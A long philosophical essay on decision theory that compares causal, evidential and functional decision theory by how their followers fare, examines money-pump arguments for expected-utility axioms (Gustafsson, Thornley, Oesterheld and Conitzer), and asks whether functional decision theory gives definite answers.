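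Preston Greene defends the standard without treating it as an argument for EDT. In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), he grants that EDT's followers get rich in Newcomb's problem, but says this doesn't vindicate their theory because their success doesn't generalise. He tests this by making both boxes transparent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of that problem, the predictor puts a million in the right-hand box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box if he saw it full. A follower of EDT who sees the million has nothing more to learn about it, so she takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the right-hand box empty.

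Greene is interested in theories whose followers get rich in both versions. He compares the decision theorist to an engineer who invents theories and a scientist who tests how well they work, as a pharmaceutical researcher tests a drug. His predecessors include David Gauthier and Christopher Meacham. Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if people who have it can expect to do at least as well as they would with any other. Meacham suggested in 2010 that if we expect one theory's followers to be generally richer, we have some reason to prefer it.

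Greene (2013) wrote in *Rationality and Success* that the standard approach requires an agent to privilege her perspective at the time of decision. A defender of success-first evaluation can ask why that moment should take priority, since even a follower of CDT would like to be a one-boxer the day before she meets the predictor.

The comparison with drug trials is helpful, but it also shows that Greene's approach leaves open when people should be assigned their theories. Suppose researchers could assign decision theories at random. If they do so before the predictor makes her predictions, one-boxers will end up $979,000 richer than two-boxers on average. If they do so after she has filled the boxes, both groups will have equally many full boxes, and two-boxers will end up exactly $1,000 richer. Both experiments are sound, but they measure different things, so a success-first theorist needs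 a reason to prefer the earlier assignment.

### Two ways of keeping score

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) explains why Schwarz advised a journal against accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's paper without major revisions. He doubts that followers of functional decision theory do better than followers of causal decision theory, because the answer depends on whether we compare how they do in a given situation or also consider which situations they come to face.

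One of his examples is blackmail, and Yudkowsky and Soares give a version with numbers. A blackmailer has information that would cost her victim $1,000,000 if published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000. Publication would also ruin the blackmailer, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. For every 10,000 victims who would refuse, she wrongly expects nine to pay. A follower of CDT pays when the threat arrives, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT refuses, because she reasons that if her decision procedure recommended refusing, the blackmailer would probably have left her alone.

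| | Follower of CDT | Follower of FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: loss once threatened | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Blackmail: average loss, threatened or not | $1,000 | $900 |
| Transparent boxes: gain on seeing the million | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Transparent boxes: average gain, million or not | $11,000 | $990,010 |

In both problems, CDT's followers do better in the situation described, but FDT's followers do better on average. If the predictor in the box problem is right 99% of the time, a follower of FDT sees the million 99% of the time and leaves the $1,000 behind. The other 1% of the time she sees an empty box and takes both, so her average is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000. A follower of CDT sees the million only 1% of the time, so her average is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000.

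One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases in which FDT does worse are either impossible or less common than those in which it does better. For example, a blackmailer who never makes mistakes would never threaten anyone who follows FDT. Schwarz replied that he had meant predictors who are very good but not perfect, so the cases are possible. He accepted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thought a better test was how well a theory does across a wide range of problems, however they came about. He admitted that he could not prove this.

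He also showed that CDT's followers can avoid many of the losses if they want different things. Suppose two prisoners are clones who reason alike. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years, and if neither does, each serves one. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But a follower who cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own looks at the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Staying silent is then never worse and sometimes better. A proud victim who would rather be ruined than give in will also refuse to pay a blackmailer, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Schwarz would build such an agent for a world like ours. He wouldn't worry that it still takes both of Newcomb's boxes, because that situation practically never arises.

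Another commenter objected that this abandons the distinction between an agent's goals and her strategy. If we may change what agents want whenever they do badly by following their theory, we can no longer use their success to judge the theory. This is a fair objection to anyone who cites the proud victim as evidence that selfish people do well by following CDT, but Schwarz was instead explaining how evolution could have produced people who resist blackmail without making them followers of FDT.

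### Procreation

So far, FDT's followers have done better on average. Schwarz designed a case in which they don't. A woman is deciding whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

Schwarz gives no numbers, so let never existing be worth 0 to her, a miserable life 1 and a happy, childless life 5. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her father did what FDT recommends, and a 10% chance that he would have had her whatever it recommends. If FDT recommends having a child, she certainly exists, and her life is worth 1. If FDT recommends against it, she has only a 10% chance of existing, so the expected value is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. FDT therefore recommends having the child. CDT recommends not having the child, since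 she already exists, and following it gives her 5.

Averaging over situations doesn't help FDT here. Her father's decision depended on what FDT recommends to people like him, not on whether his daughter would follow it. A daughter who follows CDT is just as likely to be born as one who follows FDT, and she has a happier life.

One commenter argued that the father can't have faced the same choice. The daughter has a child because her own existence seems to depend on it, so the father would have needed a father in the same position, and so on without end. Schwarz answered that she only needs reason to *believe* that her father faced the same choice. Another commenter complained that the case offers a follower of CDT a happy life without children, but offers a follower of FDT no life at all. Under FDT, she should think about it that way, but she is alive when she decides, and she would have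 the same happy life if she decided against having a child.

A third commenter suggested a more everyday example, which Schwarz tidied up. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that she would have paid him only $10 if it had recommended keeping the money. If Fred follows FDT, he compares the $11 left after returning the $9 with the $10 he would have been paid otherwise, so he returns the $9. A follower of CDT keeps all $20, because Alice based the payment on what FDT recommends and never asked whether he followed it.

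Suppose instead that Alice had predicted what Fred himself would do. She would have paid a follower of CDT only $10, while a follower of FDT would still end up with $11. So FDT's followers do $1 better than CDT's if other people respond to the person, but $9 worse if other people respond to the theory, because FDT's followers then pay for a benefit that everybody else gets free.

### Fair problems

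Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in *fair* problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They don't claim that it does best in every possible problem, since anyone could give a million dollars to people who follow EDT, and the followers of any theory could be put at a disadvantage in this way. They write that Newcomb's predictor "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers", since anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

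Some restriction of this kind is reasonable. A commenter on *Rationality is Systematized Winning* wrote that rationalists win when things are fair, or when unfairness is random over a long period, but that nobody should expect them to win when the unfairness is aimed at them. We also shouldn't blame a theory for an agent's false beliefs. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes 0.2% of refusers for payers, but a follower of FDT thinks the figure is 0.09%. She will refuse to pay and lose $2,000 on average instead of $1,000. She would have paid, following FDT, if she had known the true figure.

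The difficulty is that "depends" can mean different things. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. If "depends" means that the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, then EDT will often do better than FDT. If we use FDT's own notion of dependence, on which a prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, then Newcomb's problem is fair and FDT does best. Schwarz concludes that no independent standard of fairness shows FDT doing best.

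We can call a problem fair if any two agents who would make the same choices in it, whatever they saw, get the same payoff on average. This definition doesn't mention any theory. It excludes the problem in which a donor gives money to followers of EDT, and it includes Newcomb's problem, blackmail and the transparent boxes. But it also includes the problem in which Alice consults the theory. Anyone who returns the $9 there ends up with $11 and anyone who keeps it ends up with $20, whatever theory they follow. FDT's followers therefore lose in a problem that is fair by this definition.

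Yudkowsky and Soares notice a similar difficulty. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while others may win. This seems unfair to her, so they suggest comparing her result with a CDT agent's result against a copy of himself. But they admit they have no general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

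FDT's defenders could say that Alice's problem is unfair in the same way, because it responds to FDT's output and so singles out FDT's followers. That may be right, but a causal decision theorist doesn't accept that Fred's choice on Friday has any bearing on what Alice worked out on Monday. As he sees it, Fred had $20 in his pocket and gave $9 of it away. So the restriction to fair problems excludes rigged cases, but it excludes every case in which FDT does badly only if we accept a notion of dependence that FDT's opponents reject.

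### Is the standard circular?

Each theory's followers do best when we score them by a method that resembles the theory's own formula. If we hold fixed everything that the act doesn't cause, CDT's followers take the larger sum every time. If we compare people who have the same evidence but choose differently, EDT recommends the choice that goes with the most money, as with the termite letter. If we average over all the situations that might have arisen, people who carry out the plan that was best at the start do best. In blackmail and the transparent boxes, those people are FDT's followers.

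Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that "winning" gives very little guidance about how to choose. We can't pick a decision theory by asking which one performs best, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing well under uncertainty. A loose definition would make a very wide range of decisions rational, while a strict one requires substantive assumptions that performance itself can't justify. Discussing Newcomb's problem, a commenter on *Winning isn't enough* argued that anyone who defines winning precisely has already chosen a decision theory, so arguing from winning begs the question.

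Yudkowsky and Soares make the same complaint about the two-boxers' argument that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains. They reply that this argument holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is CDT's method for comparing acts. Every theory has its own version of the argument, they say, so it can't decide between theories. They therefore prefer to judge theories by how much utility their followers tend to achieve in practice. But if Clifton and DiGiovanni are right, this measure isn't neutral either.

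Another commenter on *Winning isn't enough* defended talk of winning, arguing that how someone would choose in a situation can affect whether it arises. Someone who would refuse to pay if threatened usually receives no threat, so a table of payoffs that begins with the threat leaves out her main advantage. That is a good reason to look at an agent's whole history as well as its last step. But it doesn't show that someone who has already received a threat should ignore that fact when she chooses, and CDT's followers deny that she should.

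The charge of circularity is serious, but FDT's defenders can partly answer it by applying CDT's own standard before the blackmailer makes a prediction. At that point, a follower of CDT expects to lose $1,000 if she remains a payer and $900 if she binds herself to refuse. CDT therefore implies that she would be better off as someone who refuses, and that she should pay up to $100 to be bound. Concluding that refusing is rational once the threat has arrived requires the further premise that the rational choice is the one the best kind of agent to be would make.

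### Which theory is right and which agent to build

An engineer who follows CDT can reject that premise and still build a machine that takes one box, which is also what an engineer who follows FDT would build. One might conclude that engineers can mostly ignore the dispute over which theory is right, and that the success of one-boxing machines hardly matters to philosophers.

One can reply that there is only one question. The rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator, so it would be strange if the standard for a good decision changed when a machine made the decision instead of a person. On this view, if CDT advises its followers to build machines that don't follow CDT, and to stop following it themselves, there must be a mistake in CDT.

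The analogy with arithmetic is only partly convincing. The causal decision theorist claims only that building a machine and taking a box are different decisions, not that good decisions are different in machines. Similarly, many utilitarians think that people who constantly calculate the general happiness produce less of it, but don't conclude that utilitarianism is false.

The two engineers will also disagree in some cases. Suppose a predictor studied the engineer on Sunday and predicted what her machine would do, and she designs the machine on Monday. According to CDT, nothing she does on Monday can change Sunday's prediction, so she should build a machine that takes both boxes if the prediction was made before Monday and one box if it was made later. An engineer who follows FDT will ignore the date if the predictor is equally reliable in both cases and modelled the same decision procedure.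 The CDT engineer's machine looks to a critic like a patched version of a faulty theory, but a causal decision theorist thinks the date matters simply because causes come before their effects.

This disagreement rests on two attractive principles. The first is that a correct theory should not advise people to abandon it. The second, which MacAskill used against FDT in his Bomb case, is that nobody should choose an act that is certain to make things worse. CDT violates the first and FDT the second. We can't decide which to give up by counting money, because CDT's followers do better if we compare them once the bomb is in the box, and FDT's followers do better if we compare them before the predictor decides whether to put it there.

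An engineer, though, has a fairly clear way to compare how well the theories' followers do. She chooses a design before her machine encounters any blackmailers or predictors, so she should consider which situations the design will bring about as well as how the machine will behave in them.

### What the critic has to supply

A critic who uses this standard must name someone who does better, but that person needn't follow a theory the critic believes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that EDT's followers do better than CDT's in some problems and worse in others, so someone who switched between the two at the right times could do better than either. They cite this as a reason to doubt both theories, even though switching between them is not itself a theory of rational choice. For Newcomb's problem alone, a critic of CDT could simply compare its followers with people who always leave the $1,000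 behind.

The alphabetical rule also wins in at least one problem, so the critic must explain why the problem she has chosen matters. She might argue that people often face problems like it, or that the theory loses for a reason that will also make it lose in other problems. She must also specify what the agents want and when the comparison begins.

The last requirement can make a good counterexample useless by this standard. Suppose we randomly assign people in Paul's position in the Psychopath Button to always press or always refrain. Psychopaths will be equally common in both groups, so those who press will average +4.5, the value CDT gave to pressing, and those who refrain will get 0. Pressing will also stop being evidence that someone is a psychopath. Yudkowsky and Soares concede something similar about the smoking case. In a population that follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't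 be correlated with the lesion, and they recommend that philosophers abandon the example. Most people still think Paul should leave the button alone, but a critic who agrees can't show it by comparing these two groups.

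## Whether an agent can be exploited

Critics who ask which theory's followers end up richer have to compare two groups of people, and the two sides disagree about how to do that. It would be simpler to show that one agent, following her own preferences, ends up with less than she could have had. Decision theorists call a series of trades that does this a *money pump*. The agent finds each trade acceptable, but together they are certain to leave her worse off. By the standard these theorists derive from this, a way of choosing is faulty if it leads someone who knows what is coming to pay for something she could have kept for free.

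### Going round in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses such trades to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. One of his examples is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. If cups A, B and C have one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

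Suppose she would pay $1 to swap any of these cups for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays a dealer $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then has the cup she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

This argument defends transitivity, or at least the part that rules out cyclic preferences. It assumes that the woman's preferences don't change along the way, that she will pay a little to get what she prefers, and that she never looks beyond the next trade. If the dealer instead announces all three trades in advance and will leave as soon as she refuses one, she can reason backwards. She would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $3 poorer, while refusing it would leave her with C and only $1 poorer. She would therefore refuse the second. The first trade then amounts to buying C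 for $1, which she is happy to do, and she has lost nothing needlessly.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dealer first asks for $1 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. She knows she would take C at the last step, so at the second step she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. If she refuses to pay, then, she will end up with B. She would rather pay $1 and keep A, so she pays, although she could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing every offer. Here her foresight leads to the loss, and the dealer doesn't need to repeat any trade.

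Few people will ever meet this dealer. Gustafsson answers that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. David Lewis, discussing similar arguments about degrees of belief, thought that the exploitation only reveals the real fault, which is valuing the same transaction in two different ways. These are good answers if the axioms are norms. They give much less support to a prediction that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, because an AI system with circular preferences loses nothing until someone makes it the right offers.

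### A pump for Allais's choices

An agent who violates the independence axiom can also be money-pumped. In Allais's problem, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them would presumably also prefer $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

Suppose someone with both preferences holds a ticket that gives her the 10% chance of $5 million. She will first learn whether the ticket is among the 89% that are worthless. If it isn't, it will give her ten chances in eleven of $5 million, and a dealer will offer her $1 million for it. She knows that she would accept, so holding the ticket gives her an 11% chance of $1 million, which she likes less than a 10% chance of $5 million. If the dealer offers, before she learns anything, to cancel his later offer for a small fee, she will pay. But she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing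 both offers.

Gustafsson also gives a longer money pump that assumes only the two choices Allais observed and a mild principle about dominated gambles. The same pump works against people who avoid Ellsberg's ambiguous bets.

The ticket holder could try to escape by resolving in advance to turn down the million. Gustafsson replies that when the offer comes, she will prefer the million and her reason for the resolution will no longer apply. He relies on the principle that what is rational at any point depends only on what one can still bring about. This is plausible, but a defender of Allais's choices can reject it, as can a follower of FDT, who judges a plan as a whole. The pump shows that Allais's preferences lead to a needless payment *if* the principle is true. Someone who still endorses those preferences after long reflection may reasonably doubt the principle instead.

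### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend in this way. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that, as it would if she were indifferent. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

Suppose A+ is slightly better than A, and an agent can't rank B against either. She starts with A+. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may swap it for B. She doesn't prefer B to A either, so she may then swap B for A. She ends up with A when she could have kept A+.

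She may make these swaps, but her preferences don't require her to. Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, once she has given up A+, she will refuse A and keep B. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she never preferred A to B.

Thornley argues that if an agent's strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the trades, the policy protects her from every money pump used to argue for completeness and never requires her to act against a preference. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could force her to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y as worse than X and left her with Z, which she likes less than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. But she would then have foreseen that both options were worse than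 X, and would have kept X.

Thornley mainly disputes the claim, common among people who work on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to needless losses. He finds no theorem that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't concern losses, and the complete class theorem, which does, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. A commenter replied with a short proof that an agent who puts a price on every swap and can't be money-pumped has no circular preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. The commenter also thought it unfair to expect a summary in English to list all of a theorem's assumptions. That is generally true, but completeness is the assumption in dispute here.

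If Gustafsson fails to establish completeness, much of the rest of his case would be damaged too. His arguments for full transitivity, for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs, and for continuity all assume completeness. He admits that the continuity argument is only close to a money pump, since the dealer has to accept a tiny risk of giving something up. But his pumps against circular preferences and against Allais's choices don't use completeness, so they survive Thornley's objection.

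### Gustafsson's precaution pump

Gustafsson agrees that the simple swap from A+ to B to A is unconvincing, because the dealer can't rely on the agent to make the second trade. His own pump for completeness is more elaborate. We can run it on the owner of the egg, supposing that a dollar or two makes no difference to how she ranks it against the album. The dealer makes these offers in order, and stops when she accepts one:

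1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse, since she can't rank the egg against the album minus a dollar. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with the album minus a dollar instead of the album, and it can't get her anything she likes better than the album. A cautious person would accept the third offer. At the second, she would then choose between the egg minus $2 and the album, and might take either. So refusing the first offer risks a loss of $2 instead of $1, and again it can't get her anything better. She pays the $1, though she could have kept the egg for free.

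Thornley's policy also blocks this money pump. An agent who follows it won't accept the album minus a dollar once she has turned down the album, and won't pay $2 once she has refused to pay $1, so she can safely refuse every offer.

Gustafsson discusses a very similar policy, of following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He grants that this policy never requires anyone to choose against a preference, but he sees nothing irrational in departing from it. By the fourth offer, the free album is gone, and her earlier refusal of it is a sunk cost. If rationality doesn't require the policy, then a rational person might not follow it, and the precaution pump still works.

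This is a reasonable defence of completeness as a norm, but a weaker reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences. Designers could build Thornley's policy into an AI system, which would then avoid the losses whether or not rationality requires it to follow the policy.

### Does the policy make preferences complete?

Some readers of Thornley's post objected that an agent who follows the policy effectively has complete preferences. After giving up A+, she consistently keeps B when someone offers her A, as she would if she preferred B to A. These readers said that decision theory is about what agents choose, and that it doesn't matter whether an agent ranked her options beforehand or decides as she goes along.

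They are right about any single series of trades. But suppose that on Monday the agent swaps A+ for B, and on Tuesday she starts with B and swaps it for A. The policy allows both swaps, because on Tuesday she hasn't turned anything down. No complete ranking of the three options permits both. To permit the first swap, it must put B at least as high as A+, and therefore above A, which forbids the second. We could restore a ranking by including the agent's history in each outcome, but then a ranking could fit almost any behaviour.

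John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to close them. Wentworth once saw nothing wrong with an agent that won't swap anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. He now thinks such an agent can do strictly better, by its original preferences, if it commits to more complete ones. Suppose an agent holding A refuses every swap it doesn't positively favour. It will turn down B, and so never reach a later offer to swap B for A+, which it prefers to A. If it committed in advance to both swaps, it would get A+.

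Thornley replied in a comment that *Why Not Subagents?* covers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted one under which the agent refuses a trade if any of its utility functions ranks the offer below what it already has. An agent that looked ahead could accept B for the sake of A+ without completing its preferences. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) supports Thornley with theorems showing that agents with incomplete preferences need not choose dominated strategies, which are worse by the agent's own preferences than another available strategy. So avoiding needless losses doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to complete its preferences, though designers might still find complete preferences simpler to build.

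### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Critics can also use this standard against a theory that maximises expected utility. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller with two boxes, each priced at $1. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

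Whichever box he takes has only a 25% chance of containing the money, so he loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Under EDT, which uses this 25% chance, he should keep his dollar.

CDT uses the probabilities he has before he takes his own choice into account. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would take nothing, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains $3 unless she predicted box 1, so

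P(money in box 1) = *p*₀ + *p*₂ and P(money in box 2) = *p*₀ + *p*₁.

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Under CDT, at least one box is therefore worth buying, with an expected gain of ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more. Once the buyer has paid, he will agree with the seller that his box is probably empty.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself on Monday to refuse the boxes, and he knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy one. On Monday he views that purchase as he would view anyone else's, and expects to lose $0.25 on it. So he pays the $0.20, though he would have lost nothing if he had refused both offers.

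Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone other than the seller could make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller would then know no more about their contents than the buyer does, which removes an advantage that might seem unfair.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller can profit even if she predicts the buyer only slightly better than chance, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict a causal decision theorist so well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT still values one of the boxes at 5 cents or more above its price, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. People are often this predictable even when they try not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

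A buyer who could choose by tossing a coin would be harder to predict and would make money in the original case. But CDT never strictly prefers the coin, and the seller could watch for a toss and empty both boxes if the buyer makes one.

James Joyce's advice to keep deliberating until one's beliefs settle doesn't help here either. Whichever box the buyer leans towards, the other looks better. His beliefs settle when he thinks he is equally likely to choose either, and each box then seems worth $0.50 more than it costs. The calculation above holds for any beliefs he might settle on.

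He could also accept the advice and defend it by pointing out that CDT changes its advice in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has made her prediction, and that EDT changes its advice once the agent has seen the million in a transparent box. But here the seller made her prediction on Sunday, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday that could justify a change. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore consider this inconsistency much worse.

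Lewis's remarks about Newcomb's problem suggest what may be the best defence of the single purchase. The seller never expects the buyer to take both boxes, so at least one always contains $3, and a buyer who walks away always passes up a $2 profit. The causal decision theorist can say that his mistake was to buy the wrong box. That is true, but he can't act on it, because whichever box he chooses will probably be the wrong one.

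One change to CDT would have the buyer carry out on Tuesday whatever plan he would have liked to bind himself to on Monday. This would save him the $0.20, but he would still buy a box in the version with only one decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that he judge each act by whichever set of probabilities is worst for it, which amounts to Ellsberg's rule with no optimism. He would then buy neither box, because each is probably empty on one of the sets. In Newcomb's problem he would still take both boxes, because that is better by $1,000 on every set. A causal decision theorist can therefore avoid the loss without becoming a one-boxer, but only by giving up maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities.

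### Yudkowsky's exercise

In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave doubters the exercise of finding the money pump in choices that supposedly violate expected utility theory, or else some money that the chooser would pass up. The exercise is good for circular preferences because it replaces a vague sense that they are odd with a definite loss. It also works on Allais's choices, where it shows that the pump depends on a principle about sticking to plans.

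But looking for trades that exploit an agent is a poor test of a theory if one tries it only on people who violate the theory. The buyer who follows CDT maximises expected utility, as CDT calculates it, at every step, and still pays $0.20 for nothing. When an agent's preferences have gaps, a critic can easily find trades that *might* lead to a loss, and may stop there without asking whether she could refuse the last one. A doubter should therefore also look for a way for the agent to avoid the loss without acting against her preferences.

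Passing up money is a less reliable sign of a fault than losing it. Suppose a dealer offers one dollar after another, without end, but anyone who accepts every offer must give all the money back and pay a fee. Wherever someone stops, she passes up a certain gain, because she could have taken one more dollar and then stopped. This is true even if all she wants is more money. Gustafsson concludes that money-pump arguments would prove too much if they counted passing up a gain as irrational, so he counts only paying for what one could have kept.

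To meet this standard, a critic must describe the offers in order, what the agent knows about them, what she will choose at each point and why, and how she could have avoided the loss. The critic doesn't need a rival theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer leave open whether to replace CDT with EDT, with another one-boxing theory or with a more cautious version of CDT, and the buyer loses his $0.20 whichever of these is right. A money pump also doesn't show which of its assumptions the agent should give up. The woman with Allais's ticket could avoid the fee by changing her preferences or by learning to keep her resolutions.

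## Whether the theory gives a definite answer

To build a money pump, a critic has to work out what the agent will choose at each point. With some theories, nobody can derive these choices, and the objection is then that the theory is too vague to be wrong.

If a critic objects that a theory gives no definite answer, asking the critic for a failure model doesn't answer the objection, because a theory must imply something definite before it can go wrong in a particular direction. Richard Ngo made this point to dxu with his comparison to fluid dynamics. As an undercutting objection, it shows only that the acts people attribute to the theory don't follow from it, not that those acts are foolish.

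Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that an agent should choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. Critics have strongly objected that it gives no definite answers. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post from June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT has no implications in any decision problem. He also objects that FDT implies that people should take the box with the bomb in it. These claims can't both be true as they stand, since a theory without implications doesn't imply that anyone should take that box. The charitable reading is that FDT has no implications yet, but would have absurd ones if its supporters completed it as they intend.

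Critics say that FDT leaves something undefined at each step an agent must take to follow it in Newcomb's problem. She has to identify the systems that run her decision procedure, suppose that the procedure gives an output it doesn't actually give, and work out what would then be in the opaque box.

### Which systems run the procedure?

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second, from a foreign country, shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each answer and then reverses its sign. If the foreign country uses a minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which description is right. Whether a predictor ran the agent's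 procedure would then depend on how we choose to interpret the predictor's symbols, and so would FDT's advice.

The calculator example alone is a weak objection to FDT. On either description, the two displays correspond in a fixed way, so if we suppose a different answer on one, we can work out what the other would show. A more serious problem is that too many physical processes may correspond to the agent's algorithm. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if we can map its physical states onto the algorithm's states, and if we can choose the map freely enough, one process runs very many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure. If so, supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well as a different prediction, and the agent would have to take this into account when she chose a box.

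We could require the predictor to run an exact copy of the agent's decision procedure, but she can make predictions without one. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she can do better than chance by asking people where they come from. She runs nothing like the agent's procedure, so a follower of FDT should apparently take both boxes. MacAskill objects that if FDT requires an exact copy, it recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

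In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares accept that a prediction based only on eye colour doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure. But if the predictor consults a reliable appointment book, they hold that the book's entry does depend on it. The book doesn't run a decision procedure any more than an eye does, but they explain that it lists a place *because* the agent's procedure outputs that place. That may well be so, but then the link can pass through things that compute nothing, and we need a rule for which links count.

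### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Functional decision theory treats a decision procedure as a mathematical function. If the function outputs "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent has to suppose that the function gives an answer it could not have given.

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay that tries to solve this problem for FDT, lists five ways to suppose that the sum is wrong. For example, addition might work as usual except for these two numbers, the numeral "1048" might refer to some other number, or arithmetic might fail so completely that no number equals itself. Each supposition has different consequences, and FDT doesn't specify which kind of change to imagine in a decision procedure.

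In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz raises three more specific worries. One is that a mathematical falsehood implies every statement. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and accepting whatever follows until they reach a contradiction. An agent who reasoned this way could suppose that FDT recommends two boxes and conclude that the opaque box would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and that it would contain a round square.

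Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still be coherent. While the agent supposes the false output, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, since she needs it to add up her winnings. But some truths of elementary arithmetic entail that the function doesn't give that output. She would be certain of those truths and certain that something they entail is false, which the laws of probability forbid. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt Joyce's representation theorem to FDT, and that theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

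His remaining worry is about how far the change spreads. We understand fairly well how to suppose that an event had gone differently at a particular time, but a function has the same outputs everywhere and always. Suppose that, under FDT, an agent should drink tea on Monday and take one box on Tuesday. When she considers drinking coffee instead, it is unclear whether she can hold fixed that she would still take one box. If she can't, she might choose tea to get a million dollars that has nothing to do with tea.

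### Where the 99% comes from

Even if we could solve these problems, the agent would still need to know how likely a full box would be if her procedure gave a different output. The 99% and 1% that Yudkowsky and Soares use come from how often the predictor is right, so they are the same figures EDT uses. This leads to a dilemma that Bentham's Bulldog considers fatal.

If the agent asks what she would expect on *learning* that her procedure outputs a certain act, she is following a form of EDT. It is called updateless because she evaluates each output from the standpoint she had before she observed anything. She would abstain in the smoking case, as ordinary EDT recommends. She would take one box if a predictor tested people for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing. Supporters of FDT reject both verdicts.

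The agent could count only what her output reveals about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog answers with a case where the lesion is harmless in itself, but an algorithm checks for it and, on finding it, damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. The output "smoke" is now evidence about another algorithm, so the agent abstains again.

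If correlation is the wrong reading, something else must determine how much another decision procedure would change if the agent's did. It can't be an irrelevant similarity, such as telling similar jokes, and it can't be how often the two procedures reach the same decision, because that is correlation. Bentham's Bulldog knows of no other plausible candidate and thinks none exists.

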